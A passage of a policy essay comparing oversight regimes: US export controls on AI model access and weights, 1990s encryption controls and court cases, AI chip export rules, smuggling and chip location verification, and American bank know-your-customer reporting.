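A scientist can therefore publish a method to the whole world without a licence, while a company that keeps a similar method secret may need a licence to explain it to a foreign employee. Since 1985, American policy has been to classify research if the government needs to restrict it and otherwise leave it alone. This protects open science, but it would help AI companies little, because they keep their most valuable methods secret and employ many foreign researchers.

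### Is using a model an export?

In June 2026 the US government applied these rules to the use of AI models. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to deny foreign nationals, including its own employees, access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safety restrictions. Anthropic replied that the weakness was minor and that rival models shared it.

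The order came in an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department had regularly sent such letters to stop chip sales to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. To obey the order and keep the models available, it would have had to check the citizenship of every customer, including Americans.

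The order's legal basis is doubtful. Harvard Law Review argues that users who query a model never see its weights or code, and that BIS has said potential access to technology alone does not count as releasing it. The government could reply that a competitor can collect huge numbers of answers and use them to train a copy of the model. Rozenshtein observes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

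No court decided the matter. According to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*, a California company sued the US government on 23 June after its Canadian developers lost access. The government lifted the order a week later (Gold 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*), and the company dropped its case. An earlier American control on model weights, which the government never enforced, formally ended in November 2026.

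### PGP and the Clipper chip

In the 1990s, the US government tried to control encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The government classed strong encryption as a munition because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications.

The government generally let companies export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible keys. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Each extra bit doubles the work, so at the same rate a 56-bit key would have taken about 26 years and a 128-bit key more than 10^23 years.

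Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991. He hurried to release it because of a Senate bill stating that makers of communications equipment should ensure that the government could read messages. Somebody posted PGP on the internet, and copies soon spread abroad. In 1993 the US Customs Service began investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case without charging him in January 1996, when people around the world were already using PGP.

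The code also left the country legally in books, because the rules covered encryption code on a disk but not the same code on paper. MIT Press published the PGP code as a book in 1995. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of a newer version and turned them back into software.

In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, another way to keep messages readable to the government. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had designed the chip to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, which the government would split between two agencies. The chip also sent a small block of data with every call. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could collect both halves of the chip's key and use them with this data to work out the key for that conversation.

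In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in how the receiving chip checked that block of data. The check used a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a modified device could try random blocks until one passed. This took about 42 minutes on average, and the device could then use the chip's strong encryption while sending the police nothing useful. Few people outside the government bought Clipper telephones, and the administration abandoned the chip. The design limited officials to lawful wiretaps but built access into every user's telephone, including those of people nobody suspected.

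### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle. The controls covered encryption but not hash functions, which scramble data in one direction only. Snuffle turned any suitable hash function into an encryption system, and Bernstein designed it partly to show that the distinction made no sense. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to export his academic paper, his source code or his instructions in English. It later withdrew the claim about the paper. Bernstein sued in 1995.

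Source code is the version of a program that people write and read. Other software translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held by two votes to one that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, and that the First Amendment's protection of speech therefore covered it. The government argued that source code can also run a computer. The majority answered that a little "direct functionality" did not remove the protection.

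The judges then treated the licence as a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. American courts allow these only with strict safeguards, including a short fixed deadline and quick review by a judge. The encryption rules gave officials 90 days, but set no time limit once an application had been referred to the President, and an applicant could not challenge the final decision in court. The rules also lacked clear standards for refusing an application. The panel struck down the rules on source code for these reasons, but emphasised that it did not consider all software expressive. It expressed no opinion on object code.

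Judge T. G. Nelson dissented. He saw source code mainly as a tool for building an encryption machine, since most people who obtain it want to use it and few can read it. He accepted that Bernstein might have a claim about his own academic work, but not that Bernstein could overturn the rules for everyone.

In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion, so it set no binding precedent. The rehearing never took place, because in January 2000 the government relaxed the rules. People could now post encryption source code publicly if they notified BIS, and after a single review companies could sell ordinary products with keys of any length to all but a few embargoed countries. American companies had complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and more than half the members of the House had sponsored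 a bill to loosen the controls. Bernstein continued to argue that the new rules restrained speech, but a judge dismissed his case in 2003 because the government was not threatening to enforce them against him.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, got a ruling that still stands. He wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law, and worried that the rules might prevent him from teaching foreign students, according to ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*. In 1997 he asked the Commerce Department to classify five programs. Within about three weeks, the department answered that four needed licences. It also said he could export the printed chapter of his textbook, but not an electronic copy containing the controlled code.

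In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that courts should consider the code's function when deciding how much the government may regulate it. Under the test the court described, intermediate scrutiny, the government must show that the harms are real and that its rule will reduce them directly. The court did not apply this test to the encryption rules, which the government had just changed. It sent the case back so that the lower court could first decide whether Junger was entitled to challenge the new rules as a whole.

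Appeals courts have therefore agreed that source code can be speech, but they have not settled whether the government may require a licence to publish it, or the status of object code. Rozenshtein describes a later case in which another appeals court held that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it.

The old limits also did lasting damage to security. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys of the 1990s, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

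### Are model weights speech?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that supported Bernstein's case, argues that restrictions on AI models raise the same free speech concerns as the old encryption controls. It grants that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited rules. A Lawfare article goes further, arguing that laws on language models regulate pure speech. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason and the narrowest workable rule. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) focuses mainly on the text that models produce.

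Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, thinks model weights resemble object code because they mainly tell a machine what to do. A programmer can read source code, but even an expert cannot read billions of numbers. He borrows an argument from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who observed that handing somebody a padlock is an excellent way to explain how it works, but that this does not make padlocks speech.

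Researchers do learn from weights. Some study the numbers to work out how a model reaches its answers, and publishing the weights lets other scientists check their results. But they have to analyse the numbers with software, which is closer to taking the padlock apart than to reading a page. Rozenshtein has the better argument on the narrow question of whether a file of weights is itself speech.

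His exceptions matter more than he acknowledges. He accepts that people may have a First Amendment right to use a model, just as the government could not ban a video game merely because its program is object code, but says most people use models over the internet and do not need the weights. But a person who runs a model on a private computer can ask it questions without any company keeping a record. If the law stopped people from publishing weights, more of them would have to use services that can monitor them.

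Existing export rules on gun files are a close parallel to limits on publishing AI model weights. Published information is normally exempt, but the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) still controls files posted online that are ready to load into a machine to make a gun. The rule treats such a file as a tool even after publication. However, a gun file has one obvious purpose, while model weights can help with homework or with a cyberattack, so a ban on publishing weights would prevent far more lawful use.

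Even if courts decided that weights are speech, the government could still restrict them if it met the required test. Under the standard the *Junger* court described, it would need evidence that a particular kind of model was dangerous and that keeping the weights private would reduce the danger. A rule that applied only above a measured level of capability, with a deadline for officials and an appeal to a judge, would have a reasonable chance of surviving in court, much better than a secret letter with no stated standard. But Congress still exempts most export control decisions from the ordinary law on court review, so a publisher refused permission today could face one of the defects the *Bernstein* panel identified.

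## Export controls on AI chips

The United States first restricted advanced AI chips as a class on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence to export such chips, or the tools for making them, to China, and it would normally refuse one. Its foreign direct product rule extended the requirement to most of the chips designed by Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, because factories in Taiwan make them with American technology.

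*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a description of these controls as the start of a "de facto non-proliferation regime" for the most advanced AI chips. Their aim resembles that of nuclear non-proliferation, but China never agreed to them, and the US government has rewritten them many times in four years.

### Performance thresholds

The 2022 rule controlled a chip if it did arithmetic fast enough and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second test mattered because a large training run splits its work among thousands of chips, which must constantly share results. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 that did the relevant arithmetic at the same speed but exchanged data more slowly, and sold it legally in China.

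In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test and relied on total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence. BIS also controlled some slower chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area, to stop buyers from combining many small chips instead.

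Nvidia then designed the H20 with a TPP of about 2,400, just under the level at which a lower tier of controls began. The new measure did not capture the chip's fast memory, which made it good at running finished models. The government blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer in return for a promised 15 per cent of the revenue. Engineers can see from any published threshold exactly what they may still sell, so BIS has had to keep adding measures. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024).

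### The diffusion rule and its control on model weights

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS published a worldwide rule, usually called the AI diffusion rule, that put countries in three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most countries, including India, Poland and Saudi Arabia, were in the middle tier. Each of them could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, with more for data-centre companies that BIS had approved.

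The rule also created the first general American export control on model weights. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those a foreign company had trained abroad on American chips. The reasoning was that limits on chips achieve little if a rival can obtain the finished model. But the control exempted published weights, along with any private model less capable than the best published one. Because anyone could still publish, the rule avoided most of the free speech objections raised against controls on encryption code. The exemption also left a large gap, since a company that needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer could have published them without one.

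The Trump administration withdrew the AI diffusion rule 48 hours before companies had to comply, according to Kharon, a sanctions-risk research firm. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports. However, BIS only announced that it would not enforce the rule and left the text in force. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, concluded that this announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act and that the diffusion rule remained legally in effect, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

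A rule of October 2023 already required a licence for chips going to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world, but after the withdrawal exporters were unsure whether it still applied. BIS confirmed only on 31 May 2026 that it did. It is unclear how many chips such subsidiaries obtained in the meantime, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

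BIS formally removed the control on weights in November 2026. By then, the government had restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models through a private letter. The diffusion rule had serious faults, but companies could read its threshold and exemptions in advance.

### The H200 and sales to China

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. This chip has the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the licensing threshold, and more memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Exporters still needed a licence, but BIS would now consider each application instead of presuming that it should refuse. An exporter had to certify, among other things, that:

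- American customers would not wait longer for their orders
- shipments of the chip to China and Macau would not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States
- an independent American laboratory would test samples from each shipment
- the buyer would check its own customers and block remote access by prohibited ones.

The applicant also had to list remote users connected with China and seven other places. These conditions gave BIS a good description of the chips and the buyer before the sale, but much less information about how the buyer used the chips afterwards.

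Official figures show that approvals far exceeded deliveries. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing data that the government normally keeps confidential. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved shipments of 879,000 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips that companies had asked to send, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, which the Pentagon had already listed as a company linked to China's military.

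After the US approved H200 sales, the main obstacle was China, which wanted its companies to buy domestic chips and admitted H200s only in limited numbers, under its own import licences. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's product family to Chinese customers in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, but did not explain why.

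### Renting chips from abroad

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may still rent one in another country. After 2022, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became major importers of advanced chips, partly because data centres there served Chinese customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, tries to stop such rentals. BIS (2026) said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation.

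Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 750 H100s) to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Linked data centres count as one. The rule also requires licences for most sales to the United Arab Emirates, and for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil unless the recipient belongs to an American company.

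The thresholds in the successive rules are easier to compare when converted into H100s:

| Rule | Limit in TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Single chip that needs a licence, since October 2023 | 4,800 | About a third of one |
| Diffusion rule, one buyer's yearly purchases without a licence | 26.9 million | About 1,700 |
| Diffusion rule, total for most countries through 2027 | 790 million | About 50,000 |
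| Chips eligible for case-by-case review for China, since January 2026 | Below 21,000 each | Up to about a third more powerful than one |
| Computing rented to Chinese companies without a licence, since November 2026 | 12 million | About 750 |

The newest limit seems strict today because 750 H100s would take almost 20 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. Four years from now, at the rate of progress estimated in *Beyond Training*, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in 90 days. The limit makes more sense as a precaution against that trend than as a barrier to today's largest training runs.

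An exporter must now find out who uses a foreign data centre and who owns those customers. If the data centre's operator cannot or will not provide this information, the rule treats the exporter as knowing that the sale is prohibited. The rule also covers operators who did not help import the chips but later begin to serve Chinese companies above the limit. It exempts computing used only for systems that recommend products or content, if the exporter reports the arrangement.

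Lawyers doubt that BIS has the authority for all of this. BIS previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the seller sends the customer no goods, software or technology. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which has not become law. BIS now claims that its 2023 rule already covered a data centre whose capacity went mostly to a Chinese company, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that BIS wants companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Companies that relied on the earlier advice have good reason to object.

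### Who checks, and what smugglers got through

The seller makes the first check. Nvidia sells many chips through server makers and distributors, so the final user may be two or three sales away. In late 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia about Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under investigation for export violations. They interviewed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and its top lawyer, and said neither seemed to be in charge of export compliance, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026). Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, compared Nvidia's controls to those of a video game chip company. Two weeks earlier, Nvidia's board had created a committee to oversee export compliance.

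BIS has few people to make the second check. In 2025 it had about a dozen export control officers abroad, and one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. They inspect every kind of controlled good, and BIS completes a little over a thousand such checks in a typical year. The IAEA spends far more time in the field, although it checks only nuclear activities. A single officer could not quickly count the chips in one large data centre, let alone return to confirm that they were still there.

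Prosecutors have brought larger and larger cases. On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Trump announced the same day that H200 sales to China would reopen. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips to China. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* mentions an earlier indictment over chips that allegedly passed through Thailand and Malaysia.

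In these cases, a company in a third country typically buys the chips, apparently legally, and somebody then sends them on to China under false documents. A licensing office that judges each sale separately can miss this, as licensing offices missed the orders for A. Q. Khan's centrifuges. Prosecutions are a poor guide to the total amount of smuggling because they cover only people who were caught, and some of those charged may not be convicted.

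The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the Financial Times later found that $1 billion worth had reached China in three months of 2025. If each chip cost $30,000 to $60,000, including its share of the server, that would be roughly 17,000 to 33,000 chips, or 67,000 to 133,000 a year at that rate. This suggests that the think tank's middle estimate is plausible, though the years and methods differ.

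Both figures are much smaller than the 879,000 chips that BIS approved for sale in six months, so if all the approved chips had arrived, legal trade would have added far more to China's computing power than smuggling. The United States was prosecuting people for diverting chips while licensing other sales on a larger scale. A government that does this has difficulty persuading allies to spend money on enforcement.

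The Senate has passed a bill to encourage more people to inform on chip smugglers. It would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their information leads to, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. This is a cheap way to find smugglers, because warehouse staff and accountants see things that an official in Singapore would not.

### How a chip can prove where it is

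Location verification would let officials check a chip's location without visiting it. Many recent AI chips contain a secret key that never leaves the chip. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its key and returns. The signature shows which chip answered, and because the number is new each time, nobody can replay an old answer. The server also measures how long the reply took.

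Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after a signal is sent, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the sender. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables do not run straight and equipment adds delay. Radio signals in air travel about 50% faster than light in fibre, so a cautious inspector would allow for 1,500 kilometres.

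Suppose an exporter has sold chips to a data centre in Malaysia, and the server that checks their location is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply over fibre from a chip there could not take much less than 20 milliseconds. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland. A slow reply doesn't show that a chip has been moved, because network congestion can also cause delays. An owner can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer, unless somebody has extracted its key. Officials would treat a slow or missing reply as a reason to send an inspector.

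Location verification, like the IAEA's cloth wipe, checks one fact and reveals very little else. It shows the server that a particular chip is switched on, connected and somewhere inside a large circle, but not who is using the chip or what it is computing. Repeated checks could show when a data centre was shut down, and several servers together could narrow down its location, which might worry a military user. The owner also has to connect the chips to an outside network, at least briefly.

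The test checks only where a chip is, so a chip in a Malaysian data centre passes even if a company in China rents it. Ansari points out that the export controls also depend on detecting rented access and checking how buyers use their chips, but provide no way to do either.

### The Chip Security Act and the dispute over back doors

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0 in March 2026, but that text did not force companies to install location tracking or remote shut-off, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach a version to the annual defence bill. That version would direct the Commerce Department to require a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism, but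 it would become law only if Congress passed the whole bill and the President signed it.

Nvidia had resisted chip tracking, which it and others in an industry group called untested and possibly infeasible, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require smaller specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the location of processors for American audits. This makes it hard for Nvidia to maintain that tracking cannot be done, though software on a customer's machines may be easier to defeat than a signature made inside the chip.

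China objected early to tracking features in chips. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20 chip, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to control the chip or read its data, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, said that building them in would be a gift to hackers, and pointed to the failure of the Clipper chip in the 1990s.

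The comparison fits a remote off switch much better than a location check. Anyone who stole control of an off switch could shut down thousands of data centres, while stolen location records would show roughly where some chips were. A government could also use an off switch against a country that had broken no rule. But a Chinese buyer cannot easily confirm that a chip has a location check and no off switch, and American politicians have proposed both. Beijing's objection also suits its policy of promoting domestic chips, so a better design might not satisfy it. Publishing the design and letting customers inspect it would still address the reasonable part of the complaint. That matters most in third countries such as Malaysia, where most of the buyers being tracked would be honest.

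### How intrusive the chip controls are

The chip controls monitor companies: chip designers, factories, server makers, distributors and data centres. Before a sale, officials see the buyer's name, the chip's specifications and the number shipped. Since November 2026 exporters have also had to collect information about data centres' customers and their owners. This brings the controls closer to know-your-customer rules, though these customers are mostly companies renting hundreds of chips. People who use a chatbot or own a gaming computer hardly appear in the records, so the chip controls are among the least intrusive controls on AI for the general public.

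The protections for the companies are weaker. BIS is largely shielded from court review, and it can issue rules without asking for comments first because Congress has exempted it from the usual procedure. Licensing data stays secret unless officials or a committee chair choose to release it. The secrecy protects business information, but it also hid how many chips BIS was approving for China while Kessler described actual exports as minimal. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals. Outsiders could not have judged that claim without the licensing data.

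A company that refuses to answer loses its supply of chips. This penalty works only while the United States and its partners control the best chips, and China is trying to replace those chips. China also receives nothing for complying. Iran accepted close inspection in 2015 in return for sanctions relief, whereas Chinese companies gain most by getting around the rules, and their government threatened countermeasures after the November rule. The controls also cannot verify any limit on American AI, since the United States decides what to restrict and does not show China its data centres.

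## Know-your-customer rules in banking

Banking rules reach far more people than the chip controls, because almost every adult in a rich country has a bank account. Banks must identify their customers, monitor their transactions and secretly report some customers to the government. Governments created these rules to fight money laundering, which disguises criminal proceeds as honest income, and later used them against the funding of terrorism. The American rules are among the oldest and best documented.

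### From the new account to the secret report

When someone opens an account, an American bank must collect their name, date of birth, address and identification number, which for most Americans is the Social Security number. It must then verify their identity, usually from a passport or driving licence. If the customer is a company, the bank must also ask who runs it and who owns 25 per cent or more of it. Proposals to make cloud companies identify the customers who rent their AI chips copy this step.

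Next the bank judges how risky the customer is. A teacher living on a salary will usually get the lowest rating. A money transfer shop, a business that takes mostly cash or a relative of a foreign minister will get a higher one, so the bank will ask more about the source of the money and review the account more often. Regulators let each bank design its own scale.

Software then monitors the payments. It might raise an alert if an account that normally receives $3,000 a month in wages takes in six cash deposits of $9,500 within two weeks and sends the whole sum abroad. An employee reviews the alert and either closes it or investigates, for example by reading the account's history or asking the customer what the money was for.

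A bank must file a currency transaction report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whether or not anybody suspects anything. The report gives the customer's name, address and taxpayer number. The bank must add up the day's transactions, so three deposits of $4,000 at different branches also trigger a report. Splitting a sum to avoid the report is a crime called structuring, even if the customer earned the money honestly.

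The other kind, the suspicious activity report (SAR), depends on the bank's judgement. Banks must file one on a suspected crime that involves at least $5,000 if they can identify a suspect, or $25,000 if they cannot, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*. There is no minimum when the suspect works for the bank. The bank normally has 30 days to file. It must not tell the customer, who might otherwise move the money or destroy evidence, so an innocent customer gets no chance to explain.

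A bank that fails to report a criminal may have to pay a large fine, but it normally loses nothing by reporting an innocent customer, because the law protects it from lawsuits over its reports. Banks therefore have good reason to report whenever they are in doubt.

Many officials can read banks' reports without asking a judge. *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026), by the Treasury's Office of Inspector General, found that in 2019 about 14,000 people at some 450 outside agencies could search the reports directly, and 11 agencies held complete copies, which they had opened to roughly 35,000 users. FinCEN had not recorded why it began handing out complete copies and had never checked whether the agencies still needed them. It now promises to reassess each agency every five years. The IAEA must protect information from uranium plants more strictly than FinCEN protects these reports.

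### The grey and black lists

Launderers can move money to countries with weaker rules, so in 1989 the G7, a group of rich democracies, created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to set common standards. Members send assessors to one another's countries and publish the results. FATF is not based on a treaty and cannot impose fines, but it puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" and the worst cases on a "black list", which in 2025 consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

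FATF can punish a country without a vote in the Security Council because banks use its lists in their own risk ratings. Foreign banks check customers from a listed country more closely, charge them more or stop dealing with them. Kida and Paetzold, in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that grey-listing reduced the flow of capital into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its annual output. Pakistan passed a series of laws to get off the grey list and left it in 2022, after four years.

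This pressure also has bad effects. A poor country may have to spend scarce money on paperwork designed for large financial centres. Some governments have cited FATF's standards when restricting charities and opposition groups, and FATF has rewritten its recommendation on charities twice, partly to discourage this.

### How American courts allowed it

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 let the Treasury require banks to keep records, including copies of customers' cheques, and to report large cash transactions. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the Act by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that keeping a record was not a search, since the government would still need legal process to obtain it. The Court did not decide whether the cash reports violated depositors' Fourth Amendment rights, because no depositor in the case claimed to have made a transaction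 large enough to report.

Justice William Douglas objected in dissent that "a person is defined by the checks he writes", since cheques reveal a person's doctors, political allies and religion. Justice Lewis Powell voted with the majority but warned that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions. Inflation has since extended the rules without a vote, because the Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and never adjusted it. The equivalent in 2023 would have been about $72,880, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by the GAO, which audits for Congress.

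Two years after *Shultz*, the Court removed much of the protection it had assumed in that case. Treasury agents investigating an illegal whiskey distillery in Georgia had used defective subpoenas to get Mitch Miller's cheques and deposit slips from two banks. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), seven of the nine justices held that Miller could not object under the Fourth Amendment. They said that the records belonged to the banks, and that anyone who reveals his affairs to another person risks that person telling the government. In 1979 the Court applied the same reasoning to the telephone numbers a person dials. Under this third-party doctrine, a person generally has no Fourth Amendment protection for records handed to a business.

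Congress responded with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. Federal agencies that want a person's bank records must normally use a subpoena, warrant or formal written request, and in most cases they must notify the customer, who can ask a court to block the request. But the Act does not bind state and local police, and it exempts grand jury subpoenas and the reports that banks must file by law. A customer can contest a request for a bank statement but is never told about a suspicious activity report (SAR) that describes the same payments.

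In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine for the first time. Investigators had obtained 12,898 location points covering 127 days from a robbery suspect's telephone company without a warrant. Five justices held that the investigators needed a warrant, because the records revealed so much about his life and because a phone creates them automatically whenever it is on. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the ruling did not "disturb the application of *Smith* and *Miller*", the cases on telephone numbers and bank records.

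Bank records now share many of the features that mattered in *Carpenter*. Card payments show where people go, and living without an account is very difficult. But lower courts have kept following *Miller*, and in 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal by James Harper. The tax authorities had obtained his records, and those of some 14,000 other customers, from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The owner of a chemical plant can make the government go to a judge before an inspection, but an account holder has no such right when a bank files a report, because the bank holds the information.

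### The rule the public rejected and the law Congress passed

On 7 December 1998 the four federal banking regulators proposed a rule called "Know Your Customer". The rule would have required each bank to identify its customers, find out where their money came from, work out their "normal and expected transactions", watch for transactions that didn't fit and report anything suspicious. Many banks already did some of this, though few customers knew about it.

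The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), one of the four regulators, received 254,394 public comments, and only 105 were in favour, or about one in 2,400, according to FDIC's *Minimum Security Devices and Procedures and Bank Secrecy Act Compliance* (1999). The Federal Reserve (1999) counted over 17,000 comments and the OCC (1999), which supervises national banks, over 16,000. Some people probably wrote to more than one regulator, so these counts can't simply be added together. The Los Angeles Times (1999) gave a lower figure of 225,000 for the FDIC on the day after comments closed, and a notice from the fourth regulator gives only a combined total of "over 200,000" for all four.

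Most of the commenters were private citizens who called the proposed rule an invasion of privacy. Banks opposed it too, mainly because of the cost and the risk of losing customers to less regulated firms. BankersOnline's *Process is Everything* claims that many commenters misunderstood the rule, and the Libertarian Party had generated a large number of the comments through an online campaign. The comments are therefore a weaker measure of informed opinion, but the regulators could find almost nobody to defend the rule. They withdrew it on 23 March 1999.

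A Congressional Research Service note of 31 August 2001 recorded that Congress had considered proposals on know-your-customer rules and enacted none. Al-Qaeda attacked New York and Washington eleven days later. On 26 October President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, which the Senate had passed by 98 votes to 1. Section 326 required the Treasury to make banks verify the identity of anyone opening an account, keep the records and check names against lists of suspected terrorists. Another section required financial institutions to run anti-money-laundering programmes.

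The new law would not have stopped the hijackers. Staff of the 9/11 Commission found that they had opened accounts in their own names with genuine documents, and that their transactions were too ordinary for the controls of the time to flag. Banks had filed no suspicious activity reports on them before the attacks. Congress chose a rule that was available and related to the subject, but it did not address how the plot had worked.

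Congress also asked much less of customers than regulators had in their rejected 1998 proposal, since showing a driving licence is easier than explaining where your money came from. Most of the rest of the proposal became law later, with little public attention. A Treasury rule that took effect in 2018 requires banks to understand the purpose of each account, build a risk profile of the customer and monitor for suspicious transactions. Banks still don't have to ask every customer about the source of their funds.

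### What the reports produce

In fiscal year 2025, companies filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million currency reports, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Officials searched the data 63.9 million times, mostly through systems in which large agencies combine it with their own files.

Investigators look at few of the currency reports. GAO found that they used FinCEN's own system to open about 5.4 per cent of those filed between 2014 and 2023. That figure excludes searches of the copies that agencies hold. With those searches included, investigators opened fewer than 3 per cent of the decade's reports in 2023 alone.

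SARs are more useful to investigators than currency reports, though the evidence is thinner. *Getting to Effectiveness*, an industry study by the Bank Policy Institute, found that 19 banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 SARs, or roughly one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that tracked follow-up, investigators contacted the bank about a median of 4 per cent of SARs and an average of 0.44 per cent of currency reports. These figures understate how often reports are used, because investigators can use one without contacting the bank.

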